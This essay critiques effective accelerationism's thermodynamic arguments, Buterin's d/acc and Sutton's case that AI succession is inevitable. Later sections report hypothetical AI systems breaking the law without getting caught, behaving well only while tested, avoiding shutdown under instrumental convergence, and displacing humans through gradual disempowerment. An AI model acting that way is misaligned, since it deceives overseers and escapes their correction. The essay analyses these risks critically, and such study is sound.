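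Landauer's limit begins to matter in Sharma's most extreme scenario, in which the largest AI training runs grow tenfold every year until 2035. They would then need a billion times as much computation as in 2026. Even if developers used a thousand times as much energy, they would have to improve efficiency a millionfold, to 10¹⁸ operations a joule. Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 3.5×10²⁰ bit erasures a joule, and a single arithmetic operation involves many bits, so Sharma concludes that this efficiency would be at or near the limit. He treats the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction.

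### Heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which limits how far up the scale a civilisation can move without leaving its planet. Suppose humanity reached Type I by releasing 10¹⁶ watts on Earth from nuclear fusion. The Earth's surface area is 5.1×10¹⁴ square metres, so the extra heat would come to about 20 watts per square metre. The planet reflects about 30% of sunlight and absorbs the rest, about 238 watts per square metre. To stay in balance, it would have to radiate 258 watts per square metre instead of 238.

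The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. An 8% increase in radiated heat therefore requires only a 2% increase in temperature. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at about 255 kelvin, and 2% of that is roughly 5 °C. This figure excludes feedbacks, such as extra water vapour trapping more heat or melting ice exposing darker ground, which would probably add to the warming.

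The calculation covers only heat new to the planet, such as that from fusion, fission or fossil fuels. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats solar and wind power as thermally safe because they redirect energy that the Sun was already delivering. That is nearly right, but a dark solar panel on bright desert sand adds some heat by absorbing sunlight that the sand would have reflected.

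Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. This would take about 500 years if energy use grew by 2% a year, and 67 years at 15%. Their model leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would shorten the 67 years by about five. People would have to stop increasing their energy use long before then, since at 15% growth they would pass 10¹⁶ watts, and 5 °C of warming, after about four decades.

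Zhu and Zhu think the danger is much closer. Their second paper proposes treating AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary", alongside the nine environmental limits that earth scientists already use, and announces a 6.5-year countdown to 1.5 °C of global warming. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19×10²² joules a year. They put the remaining margin at 0.3 °C and estimate that warming the climate system by that much takes 1.42×10²³ joules, which the Earth would accumulate in 6.5 years at the current rate.

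The countdown has very little to do with AI. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". In their third paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), they calculate that all the heat human machines release is 1/36 of the imbalance, and attribute the rest to the atmosphere trapping more of the Sun's heat. Data centres account for about 1/15,000 of the imbalance. The 6.5-year countdown also implies warming of almost half a degree a decade, well above the quarter of a degree or so that climate scientists have measured recently.

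In the worst of Zhu and Zhu's scenarios, uncontrolled growth in computing cuts the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat alone to cut it to five, AI's average heat output over those years would have to be more than ten times humanity's current total. Nothing in the data on energy use suggests such an increase. AI can still worsen the climate much sooner if its electricity comes from coal or gas, because the carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat long after the power station's own heat has escaped to space.

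Zhu and Zhu also argue that AI could reduce waste heat. Planning better routes for the world's cargo ships, for example, would use far less energy than the ships would save in fuel. They recognise that such savings tend to make activities cheaper, so people do more of them. Whether AI cools or heats the planet would then depend on how much of the savings people use for further growth. The papers describe four possible futures but give no measurements that would help a reader choose between them.

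Moving computers into space would keep their heat away from the Earth. The first Zhu and Zhu paper supports this as a long-term solution and mentions Musk's plans approvingly, provided that each satellite saves the Earth more heat than its launch releases. But the second paper concludes that orbital computing can't grow enough to relieve the planet of this heat. A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so satellites have to radiate all of it, which could take several square kilometres of radiators for gigawatts of computing. SpaceX counts cooling as an advantage of orbit because satellites need no chillers or fans. Both points are correct, and the choice comes down to cost. At today's energy use, protecting the Earth from waste heat is a weak reason to pay for orbital computing, since all of humanity's waste heat warms the planet by only about 0.01 °C before feedbacks.

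### What a higher score is worth

The Kardashev scale measures how much energy a civilisation uses, not how much it benefits from that energy. If a city replaced its LED lamps with incandescent bulbs of equal brightness, it would use several times as much electricity for lighting, and the world's score would go up. If a country replaced its coal power stations, which lose more than half of their fuel's energy as heat, with wind turbines supplying the same amount of electricity, the score could go down.

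Energy matters to welfare. According to Rice University, world energy use has increased sixfold over more than seventy years, and life expectancy has risen by roughly half. Better medicine contributed too, but clean water, hospitals and fertiliser all need energy. But the world economy grew fourteenfold over the same period, so each joule came to support more than twice as much economic output. Among rich countries, the link between energy use and life expectancy is also weak. Americans use about twice as much energy per person as the Japanese but die several years younger on average.

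A Scientific American article criticises the scale for leaving out art, society and people's understanding of themselves. It compares growth for its own sake to plagues of locusts and to cancer, but accepts that the scale makes some sense as a rough guide to how a technological civilisation might grow. It also questions whether capturing a whole star would be useful, because the energy would arrive as electricity near the star, while a fleet of starships would need its power on board. Fusion, if it works, could meet any need that people can now imagine, and would not require enclosing the Sun.

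Ćirković reviews several alternative scales. The astrophysicist John Barrow ranked civilisations by how small a thing they can manipulate, from building materials down through genes and atoms to elementary particles. Another scheme ranks them by the size of the disaster they could survive. Sagan also suggested a scale for the amount of information a civilisation holds. On any of these scales, a civilisation could advance far without using more energy. Ćirković imagines a civilisation whose members have all uploaded themselves into a virtual world running on tiny, efficient machines. It might be far ahead of humanity in everything its members cared about, yet astronomers using Kardashev's scale would overlook it.

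Ćirković still defends the scale, and he makes a good case for using it as Kardashev originally intended. Astronomers can't observe another civilisation's art or happiness across interstellar distances, but they might observe its energy use. The scale's steps also follow how matter is distributed, in planets, stars and galaxies. Even the proposal for the disaster-based scheme concedes that the safest civilisations would be spread over the most space, which tends to place them higher on Kardashev's scale.

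A second defence is that energy limits what any civilisation can do, whatever it values. Growing food, moving things and erasing bits all take some energy, however ingenious the method. This is true, but it makes the score only an upper limit on what a civilisation can do, and one can be so far below that limit that raising it makes little difference. If Zhu and Zhu's figure for logic gates is right, engineers could in principle make them 100,000 times more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. For irreversible computing, that would achieve as much as multiplying the energy supply by 100,000, an increase that would take humanity well past Type I.

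Waste matters less when the differences in power are enormous. A civilisation that wasted nine-tenths of its energy would score only 0.1 higher than an equally capable one that wasted none, whereas a planet and a star are a full point apart. An astronomer looking for Dyson spheres can therefore ignore waste, but someone deciding what to build on or around the Earth can't, because the differences at stake are much smaller. SpaceX's million satellites would add 0.0003 to humanity's score, less than people would add by wasting enough energy to raise the world's consumption by 1%.

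## The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, and its founders claim to have physics on their side. The best known of them is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a company that designs hardware for AI. He announced the movement in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later he and a co-author who goes by bayeslord published their reasoning as a list of short points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). The argument runs roughly as follows:

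1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Living things do this well, and by copying themselves they do more of it, so evolution is a special case of the first premise.
3. Intelligence does it better still, because it finds new sources of energy faster than evolution can. Markets are also a form of intelligence, since they direct resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
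4. The universe therefore tends towards larger and smarter civilisations.
5. People should speed this up, above all by developing AI and leaving it to the market.
6. Nothing in the argument depends on what an intelligence is made of, so people should have no special loyalty to biology.

Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in petrol. Entropy roughly measures how many ways a system's atoms could be arranged without changing how the system looks from outside. When petrol burns and its heat spreads through the air, free energy falls and entropy rises.

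The first four steps are a forecast and the fifth is a prescription. The value judgement that should connect them, that larger and smarter civilisations are better, is missing. Instead, Verdon and bayeslord write about following the "will of the universe". They also switch a key word. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts with matter converting free energy into entropy, but ends with civilisations converting free energy into "utility". Producing entropy is not the same as producing utility, since burning down a library also produces plenty of entropy.

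The sixth step doesn't require humans to die out. Verdon and bayeslord think consciousness will have to move to non-biological bodies to reach the stars, and Verdon considers himself a "post-humanist". But in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said he expected people who augment themselves with AI to coexist with AI that has no biological basis.

A footnote credits the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) describes an essay in which the philosopher Vincent Lê explains that Land sees capitalism as uniquely suited to creating a superintelligence and making humans extinct. Lê thinks today's accelerationists have departed radically from this view. Verdon certainly has, since he lists human flourishing and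 a growing population among e/acc's goals.

### What Crooks and England worked out

Friction stops a rolling billiard ball by turning its motion into heat in the cloth. No law of mechanics forbids the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth all happen to push together and set the ball rolling again, but it is absurdly unlikely. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published a relation that gives the odds:

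P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

P(forward) is the probability that a system, starting in one state, follows a particular path to another. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces the path if it starts in the final state with every velocity reversed. ΔS is the entropy that the forward process produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces entropy equal to 10 times k is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

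*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, applies Crooks's relation to billiards. A 170-gram ball moving at two metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy. Turning that energy into heat at room temperature produces about 8×10¹⁹ k of entropy, so the ratio of the two probabilities has about 36 quintillion digits. Experimenters have confirmed the relation in much smaller systems, where reversals sometimes happen.

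The physicist Jeremy England, then at MIT, applied the same reasoning to living things. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which appeared in a journal the following year, compared a dish holding one bacterium with the same dish after the bacterium has divided. The general result is:

ΔS / k ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here ΔS is the entropy produced when a replicator makes one copy of itself, g is the rate at which it copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into its ingredients. A replicator that multiplies quickly and rarely falls apart must therefore produce a lot of entropy.

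England estimated the least heat the gut bacterium *E. coli* could give off when it divides, which it can do every 20 minutes. About 1.6 billion chemical bonds hold its proteins together, and each would take around 600 years to break unaided in water. England calculated the minimum from the tiny chance that all of them would break in the time one division takes. The bacterium actually gives off less than three times that much heat.

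The bound can also rule out some kinds of self-copying. For an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years, England's minimum is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction releases too little energy for a DNA molecule to copy itself that fast. England suggested that this might help explain why life began with RNA.

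England's relation sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must dissipate, and dissipating more than that achieves nothing by itself. An aircraft needs a certain amount of fuel to cross the Atlantic, but pouring extra fuel onto the runway won't get it there sooner. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the relation by a different route and judged that it rests on "serious physical ideas". But even in his summary in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), a replicator that dissipates more heat only "has the potential to grow faster".

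Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the bound doesn't even constrain how fast real replicators grow and decay. Suppose each replicator copied itself at a fixed rate g and fell back into its ingredients at a fixed rate δ. In a population of n replicators, building one more would then have to produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ) + ln n, in units of Boltzmann's constant. That minimum rises without limit as the population grows, but building a bacterium produces a finite amount of entropy, so no real replicator can behave this way.

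When a real replicator such as a bacterium dies, it breaks down into waste rather than back into the sugar and oxygen it consumed. Because growth and this kind of decay are separate processes, Kolchinsky concludes that no universal law connects their rates to the heat given off in copying. He uses the same theoretical framework as England and calls England's proposal "stimulating and elegant". He doesn't dispute Crooks's relation, only this application of it.

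### Comparing possible futures

Verdon told the podcast that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". The word "exponentially" comes from Crooks's relation, which compares a process with its own reversal. The e/acc argument instead requires comparing two different futures, such as one full of superintelligent machines and one without them.

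Crooks's relation can be rearranged to do that. Suppose a system starts in state A and could follow one path to B or another to C, and ignore the detail about reversing velocities. Dividing one version of the relation by the other gives:

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × exp((ΔS_B − ΔS_C) / k)

The exponential term favours the outcome that produces more entropy. But it is multiplied by a ratio that compares how easily each outcome would reverse, and this ratio can cancel the advantage.

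A cup of coffee cooling from 80 °C to room temperature, for example, gives off about 60 kilojoules. If the hydrogen in the coffee fused into helium, it would give off nearly 300 million times as much energy and produce vastly more entropy. The exponential favours fusion by a margin too large to write out, but the coffee just cools, because hydrogen nuclei repel one another so strongly that they practically never fuse at that temperature. The same barrier blocks the reverse reaction, which makes the ratio in front of the exponential small enough to more than cancel it. Predicting what the coffee will do therefore requires information about nuclear forces that the entropy totals don't contain.

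England later compared outcomes directly in the paper "Statistical Physics of Adaptation". According to the LessWrong analysis, which finds no error in the derivation, four things make an outcome more likely: being closer to thermal equilibrium, being easier to reverse, dissipating more energy on average, and dissipating similar amounts whichever path the system takes. So greater average dissipation makes an outcome more likely if the other three are equal, but nobody knows how to calculate those three for a planet or an economy. The theory also assumes that something outside the system is doing work on it, as sunlight does on the Earth. Nothing outside the universe is known to do work on it, so the theory can't reveal the universe's "will".

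England has been more careful than his admirers. In a 2015 article, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that the idea should seem "too simple" to be true and that reality is more complicated. E/acc also overlooks a point in his earlier paper, that physics deals with atoms and has no category for life, so atoms count as "two bacteria" only once an observer has decided what a bacterium is. According to a letter in Inference, a science review, experiments had confirmed Crooks's relation, but none had yet tested dissipative adaptation.

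A more general law, the principle of maximum entropy production, could in theory fill the gap. It holds that a system with energy flowing through it settles into whichever steady state produces entropy fastest. In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge used it to estimate how much heat moves from the tropics to the poles, and came close to the real pattern. But no derivation of the principle is generally accepted, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine proved something close to the opposite for many systems near equilibrium, which settle into the state that produces entropy most slowly.

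Rolf Landauer, who discovered the limit on erasing information, argued that no rule of this kind can be universal, because which state prevails can depend on everything the system passes through on the way. The online notebook *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Thermodynamics* endorses his argument. In *Deriving the Forces of Nonequilibria from Two Laws*, Yang and Dill (2024) write that nonequilibrium physics has lacked the kind of general foundation that equilibrium physics has. They propose basing one on the maximisation of "path entropy". Path entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a system's possible histories, not how much entropy the system produces, so the proposal does not give e/acc the support its name might suggest.

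### A shell around the Sun

Suppose physics did favour whatever produces the most entropy. It still wouldn't follow that it favours intelligence.

The Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts of light from a surface at about 5,800 K. For thermal radiation, the entropy carried away each second is

(4/3) × power / temperature

which for sunlight comes to 8.7×10²² joules per kelvin. Now imagine an opaque shell enclosing the Sun at 1.7 times the Earth's distance. It would absorb all the sunlight, settle at about 300 K and radiate the same power outward as infrared. The entropy leaving each second would be 1.7×10²⁴ joules per kelvin, about nineteen times as much, because 5,800 divided by 300 is about 19.

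A thick enough cloud of dust at the same distance would produce as much entropy as a Dyson sphere, because the formula contains only power and temperature. This is therefore not a reason to expect Dyson spheres in particular, as an e/acc supporter might think. Computation in the shell would not produce any extra entropy, since the electricity that the computers used would leave as the same 300 K heat. A larger, colder shell would produce more. At 30 K it would produce ten times as much entropy as the 300 K shell, though it would have to be about 170 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

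The best reply is that no such dust cloud is about to form around the Sun, whereas engineers might one day build a shell, so intelligence could be the only practical way to produce all that entropy. But the forecast then depends on whether engineers will be able to build a shell and will want to, which is not a question about thermodynamics.

The same problem arises on Earth, where nearly all the sunlight absorbed ends up as heat, with or without forests. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives about the same total amount of sunlight, and according to the LessWrong analysis it dissipates that energy without any life. By the analysis's calculations, dropping a supply of nutrients into any realistic black hole would also produce more entropy than letting bacteria feed on the nutrients and multiply. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy would therefore have little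 reason to favour bacteria or people.

Verdon argues on the podcast that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. Per kilogram, a person even gives off about 7,000 times as much heat as the Sun. But the exponent in Crooks's relation contains the total entropy produced, and the Sun produces far more entropy in total than a person does.

Verdon and bayeslord also tell readers not to worry about superintelligences that feel nothing ("zombies"), because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic advantage. They give no evidence for this, and the dust shell suggests that dissipation requires no experience.

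### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. Even if physics guaranteed greater intelligence, step 5 wouldn't follow from step 4 without the missing value judgement.

Verdon has answered this in several ways. In a thread on X, he claimed that physics *can* derive what ought to be, if "ought" means what is probable. He admitted that he was deliberately mixing two definitions. He also argued, more seriously, that people get their values from their culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that survive will be the ones that help their hosts grow. This may fairly predict which values will be common, but it doesn't make them right. Empires that kept slaves outgrew their neighbours for centuries, for example, but their success didn't justify slavery.

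On the podcast he was more direct. Thermodynamic adaptation "got us here", he said, and "that process is good and we should keep it going", which he called e/acc's core thesis. This avoids Hume's objection by openly adding a value premise, but the premise then needs a defence. Verdon argues that people have a responsibility to continue the process that produced them. That process also relied on most children dying young, which people have largely stopped, and hardly anyone thinks they had a duty to let it continue. Verdon also appeals to the people who could live in a larger civilisation, but that is a moral argument and doesn't depend on entropy.

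His argument about adaptation draws more on biology. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In Verdon and bayeslord's summary, average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows by 10% a year and the other half doesn't grow, so average growth is 5%. A year later the growing companies make up slightly more of the economy, and the average has risen to 5.24%, although no company is growing faster. If every company grew by 5%, the average would stay at 5%. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that regulation does harm by suppressing variety.

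This is a good reason to let people experiment. But "fitness" here means only the rate of growth, so the result is the same whether the fast-growing companies sell vaccines or cigarettes. Verdon answers that markets are cautious by themselves, because nobody puts money into things that harm them. That argument works when the buyer bears the harm, but not when the harm falls on other people, as it would if an AI system helped someone release a virus.

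Verdon is most persuasive when he argues against central control, and that argument hardly depends on the physics. He and bayeslord argue that regulators use models too simple for a chaotic society, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that a central authority is a single target for corruption. On the podcast, Verdon named the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies and the government as one of the biggest existential risks. He also warned that safety is a perfect excuse for such concentration, because someone who is 99.99% safe can always ask for 99.999%, and each further increase may require more surveillance.

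These dangers are real, and people unfamiliar with Jeremy England's work worry about them too. They are reasons to have many independent AI developers and to limit government power, but they don't justify faster development. A rule requiring every developer to test its models would slow development without putting anyone in charge of it.

Verdon also rejects estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because he says society is too chaotic to predict. Yet he says the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and he could argue that society is predictable in the same way. But physicists know which average to take for a gas and can check their answer against a gauge, and nobody has done anything similar for civilisations.

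If the universe really favoured acceleration exponentially, it would also be odd for acceleration to need a movement. Gravity, as the LessWrong analysis notes, works without anyone being persuaded to obey it. Verdon's explanation is that optimism is partly self-fulfilling, since people who expect a better future are more likely to build one. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on what people believe and decide, which is hard to reconcile with a law of nature.

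### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called "d/acc" in late 2023. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential", the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. Buterin shares Verdon's optimism about technology and distrust of concentrated power, but doesn't claim that physics supports his position.

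He argues from more ordinary premises. Technology has mostly made life better. Some inventions help attackers and others help defenders, and people can influence which come first by choosing what to fund and build. He concludes that they should speed up the protective ones. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, lists fields that supporters favour, including pandemic defence, computer security, better ways for the public to establish what is true, and AI that no single company controls. Clean indoor air, for example, would protect people from a new virus whoever made it.

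Buterin also questions whether speed and competition will keep power spread out. He told 80,000 Hours, a podcast about global problems, that the outcome depends on how AI grows. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But AI may also speed up its own improvement, which would raise the growth rate. If that rate rises in proportion to capability, an AI that starts 10% ahead will be eleven times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold. In the worst case Buterin describes, whoever makes a sudden breakthrough can then make all the later ones first. In these cases, going faster would produce the concentration of power that Verdon fears.

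In 2023, Verdon replied that competitors kept appearing, and he named five developers of advanced models besides Google. That is evidence against a runaway lead so far, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

The two men differ more sharply over slowing down. In January 2025 Buterin suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, in case AI became an emergency. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. This is in tension with decentralisation and close to the central control that Verdon warns about, though Buterin meant it for a crisis and wanted no single body in charge of it.

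Buterin and Verdon debated on 25 March 2026 in the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which covered thermodynamics, open-source AI and whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Buterin compared a single actor's control of the most advanced AI to a nuclear monopoly, while Verdon argued that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Neither argument requires physics, but Verdon hasn't given the physics up. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview, has a chapter of more than twenty minutes on e/acc's "physics framework".

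In 2023 he had described d/acc as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety, and said the best balance between centralisation and decentralisation always lies "somewhere in the middle". He said he had started e/acc as a counterweight because Silicon Valley had become too pessimistic. That is a reasonable motive for a movement, but it applies only while Silicon Valley is too pessimistic, whereas a law of thermodynamics would always apply.

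The main difficulty for d/acc is telling defensive technologies from offensive ones. An AI that finds software flaws helps a company to repair them and a criminal to exploit them, and whether it does more good than harm may depend on who gets it first. Buterin's programme therefore requires judgements about particular technologies, some of which will be mistaken. But people can discover these mistakes by looking at who gets hurt, and change what they fund.

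## The argument that AI succession is inevitable

Buterin's programme assumes that people can choose which technologies come first. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks they cannot choose whether AI succeeds humanity. Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. In July 2023 he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at a conference in Shanghai. When advertising it, he advised people to prepare for the inevitable succession from humanity to AI and not to fear it. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) still called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

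He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree about how anyone should run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

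Unlike Verdon, Sutton doesn't appeal to entropy. He concludes that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, so his forecast would come true without AI replacing anybody if people enhanced themselves and stayed in charge. He also allows that succession could go well or badly. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion, but pointed out that people still have reason to ask what kind of change is coming, as a Russian who was tired of the tsar had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks had in mind.

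### Testing the premises

Sutton's argument is strengthened by the fact that no one governs the whole world today, so a single builder could create superintelligence even if everyone else held back. Suppose ten groups could build it, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for one year and about 0.6% for ten years.

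But that calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, and an agreement would make each group's restraint depend on the others'. Countries can reach agreements without a world government. For example, every country has ratified the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sutton's argument requires that humans will always be unable to coordinate, and a reply to the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton*, denies this.

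His own politics suggests that he doesn't take failure for granted. In a lecture in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he urged his audience to "resist the calls for centralised control" of AI because he fears that the controllers would become authoritarian. This resistance would be unnecessary if centralised control were impossible, and if campaigners can keep AI development decentralised, others might manage to centralise it.

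The premise that researchers will figure out how intelligence works is probably the safest of the four. The brain is a physical object, so at least one way of producing intelligence exists. The argument doesn't require researchers to understand intelligence, since engineers can build things they don't understand. Developers train today's AI models without knowing in detail how they work.

This is a problem for another of Sutton's claims. He told Patel that the universe is moving from "replicators", such as plants and people, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to designed beings whose makers understand them. If superintelligence grew out of today's models, its makers would not understand it. Sutton doubts that superintelligence will develop that way. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks large language models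 amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

There is also little reason to expect a technical barrier at exactly the human level. Computers are free of the constraints on a human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on 20 watts. Even an AI only as capable as one good engineer could run as a million copies. Sutton did mention that if an AI sent out copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorbed what they had learnt, the incoming knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and "you can lose your mind this way". That might limit the size of a single mind, but hardly to the size of a human one. But whether developers *will* go past the human level depends on their choices, so this premise is only as secure as the claim that nobody can stop them.

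The most doubtful premise is that intelligence brings resources and power. It holds up well in comparisons between species. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and attribute this to human intelligence. Within our species the link is much weaker. Presidents and billionaires are not the cleverest people alive, and most brilliant mathematicians work for somebody else. Chess programs have been far better than every human player for about two decades without acquiring any resources.

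AI might gain power because people give it some. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued at a Toronto conference in June 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. But people could refuse, so to show that succession is inevitable, Sutton would have to explain why they won't. Other researchers have described two mechanisms that might provide a reason, and neither requires an AI to want power.

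### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution will shape AI whatever its developers intend. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, because companies use different models, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whatever sells.

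Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options and will tend to make more money, so other companies will copy it.

To show that this logic isn't limited to living things, he cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

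Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, E(w Δz), accounts for any change in the trait between an original and its copies.

Suppose that 1% of AI agents are willing to break the law, and that these agents make 10% more copies of themselves than the rest. If every copy is exact, only the covariance matters, and lawbreakers will make up 99% of the population after about 96 generations. That would take 2,400 years with human generations of 25 years, but eight years if a new generation of AI came out every month.

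Now suppose that developers retrain the copies, and at least one in eleven of the lawbreakers' copies becomes law-abiding. This cancels the 10% advantage, and lawbreaking never spreads. The same equation covers both cases, so the outcome depends on how reliably developers can find and remove the trait. Hendrycks is pessimistic about that. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

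The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks has the wrong kind of evolution in mind. AI meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but people with foresight decide which systems to copy and what to change. To them this looks more like domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. Engineers also borrow ideas from competing products and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes that parents pass to offspring. They argue that even fierce market competition therefore need not produce selfish AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision.

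Domestication is the better analogy for AI today, but it is only partly reassuring. Breeders select for the traits they want, which are not always good for anyone else. They have produced fighting dogs as well as docile ones, and an army might prefer an aggressive AI. Domestication also depends on breeders controlling which animals reproduce, and people will have less say in which traits AI systems pass on once those systems do most of the work of building their successors.

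AI might also seek power without being selected for it. According to instrumental convergence, an intelligent AI would seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach almost any goal. In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

Hendrycks wrote his paper as a warning. He believes people can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic", and he calls for research on AI safety and for enough cooperation between companies and between countries to remove the competitive pressure. Anyone who cites him to show that people should accept succession reverses his conclusion.

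### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI breaking a rule. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because both depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

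If AI did nearly all the work, most of that dependence would disappear. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. This could happen even if few people chose it, because a company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did the same would fall behind its rivals.

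Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If governments shared out the wealth from AI, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. In the milder version, people grow richer but have less and less say in decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in human extinction.

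Some people who do little work already have power. Pensioners in rich democracies vote in large numbers and own a great deal of property. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Both cases suggest that people can keep their influence when others no longer need their labour, provided they had secure rights beforehand. But working people still staff the governments that protect pensioners, and Norway still needs its citizens' labour. No society has ever managed without human workers, so there is no direct historical test.

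*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for showing society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. Jedlička expects people to react to the mere prospect of superintelligence, possibly with serious social conflict, and thinks this could redirect or reverse the trend. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, comparing a new technology to an open door that people may decline to walk through.

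Jedlička is right that any forecast covering decades should allow for resistance, though even widespread resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder just as it became more urgent.

Like Hendrycks, they describe a danger they want to prevent. They suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AIs may own, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in the economy. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

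### Inevitable in what sense?

Hendrycks and Kulveit's group give reasons to think that humans will lose control unless states coordinate, while Sutton claims that succession will come whatever anyone does. The first forecast gives governments a strong reason to negotiate, whereas the second implies that negotiating is pointless. Sutton's only argument for ruling out coordination is that the world has no consensus or central authority, which is true now but may not stay true.

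He also told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An inevitable succession doesn't seem to meet that condition, because people would have no power to refuse it.

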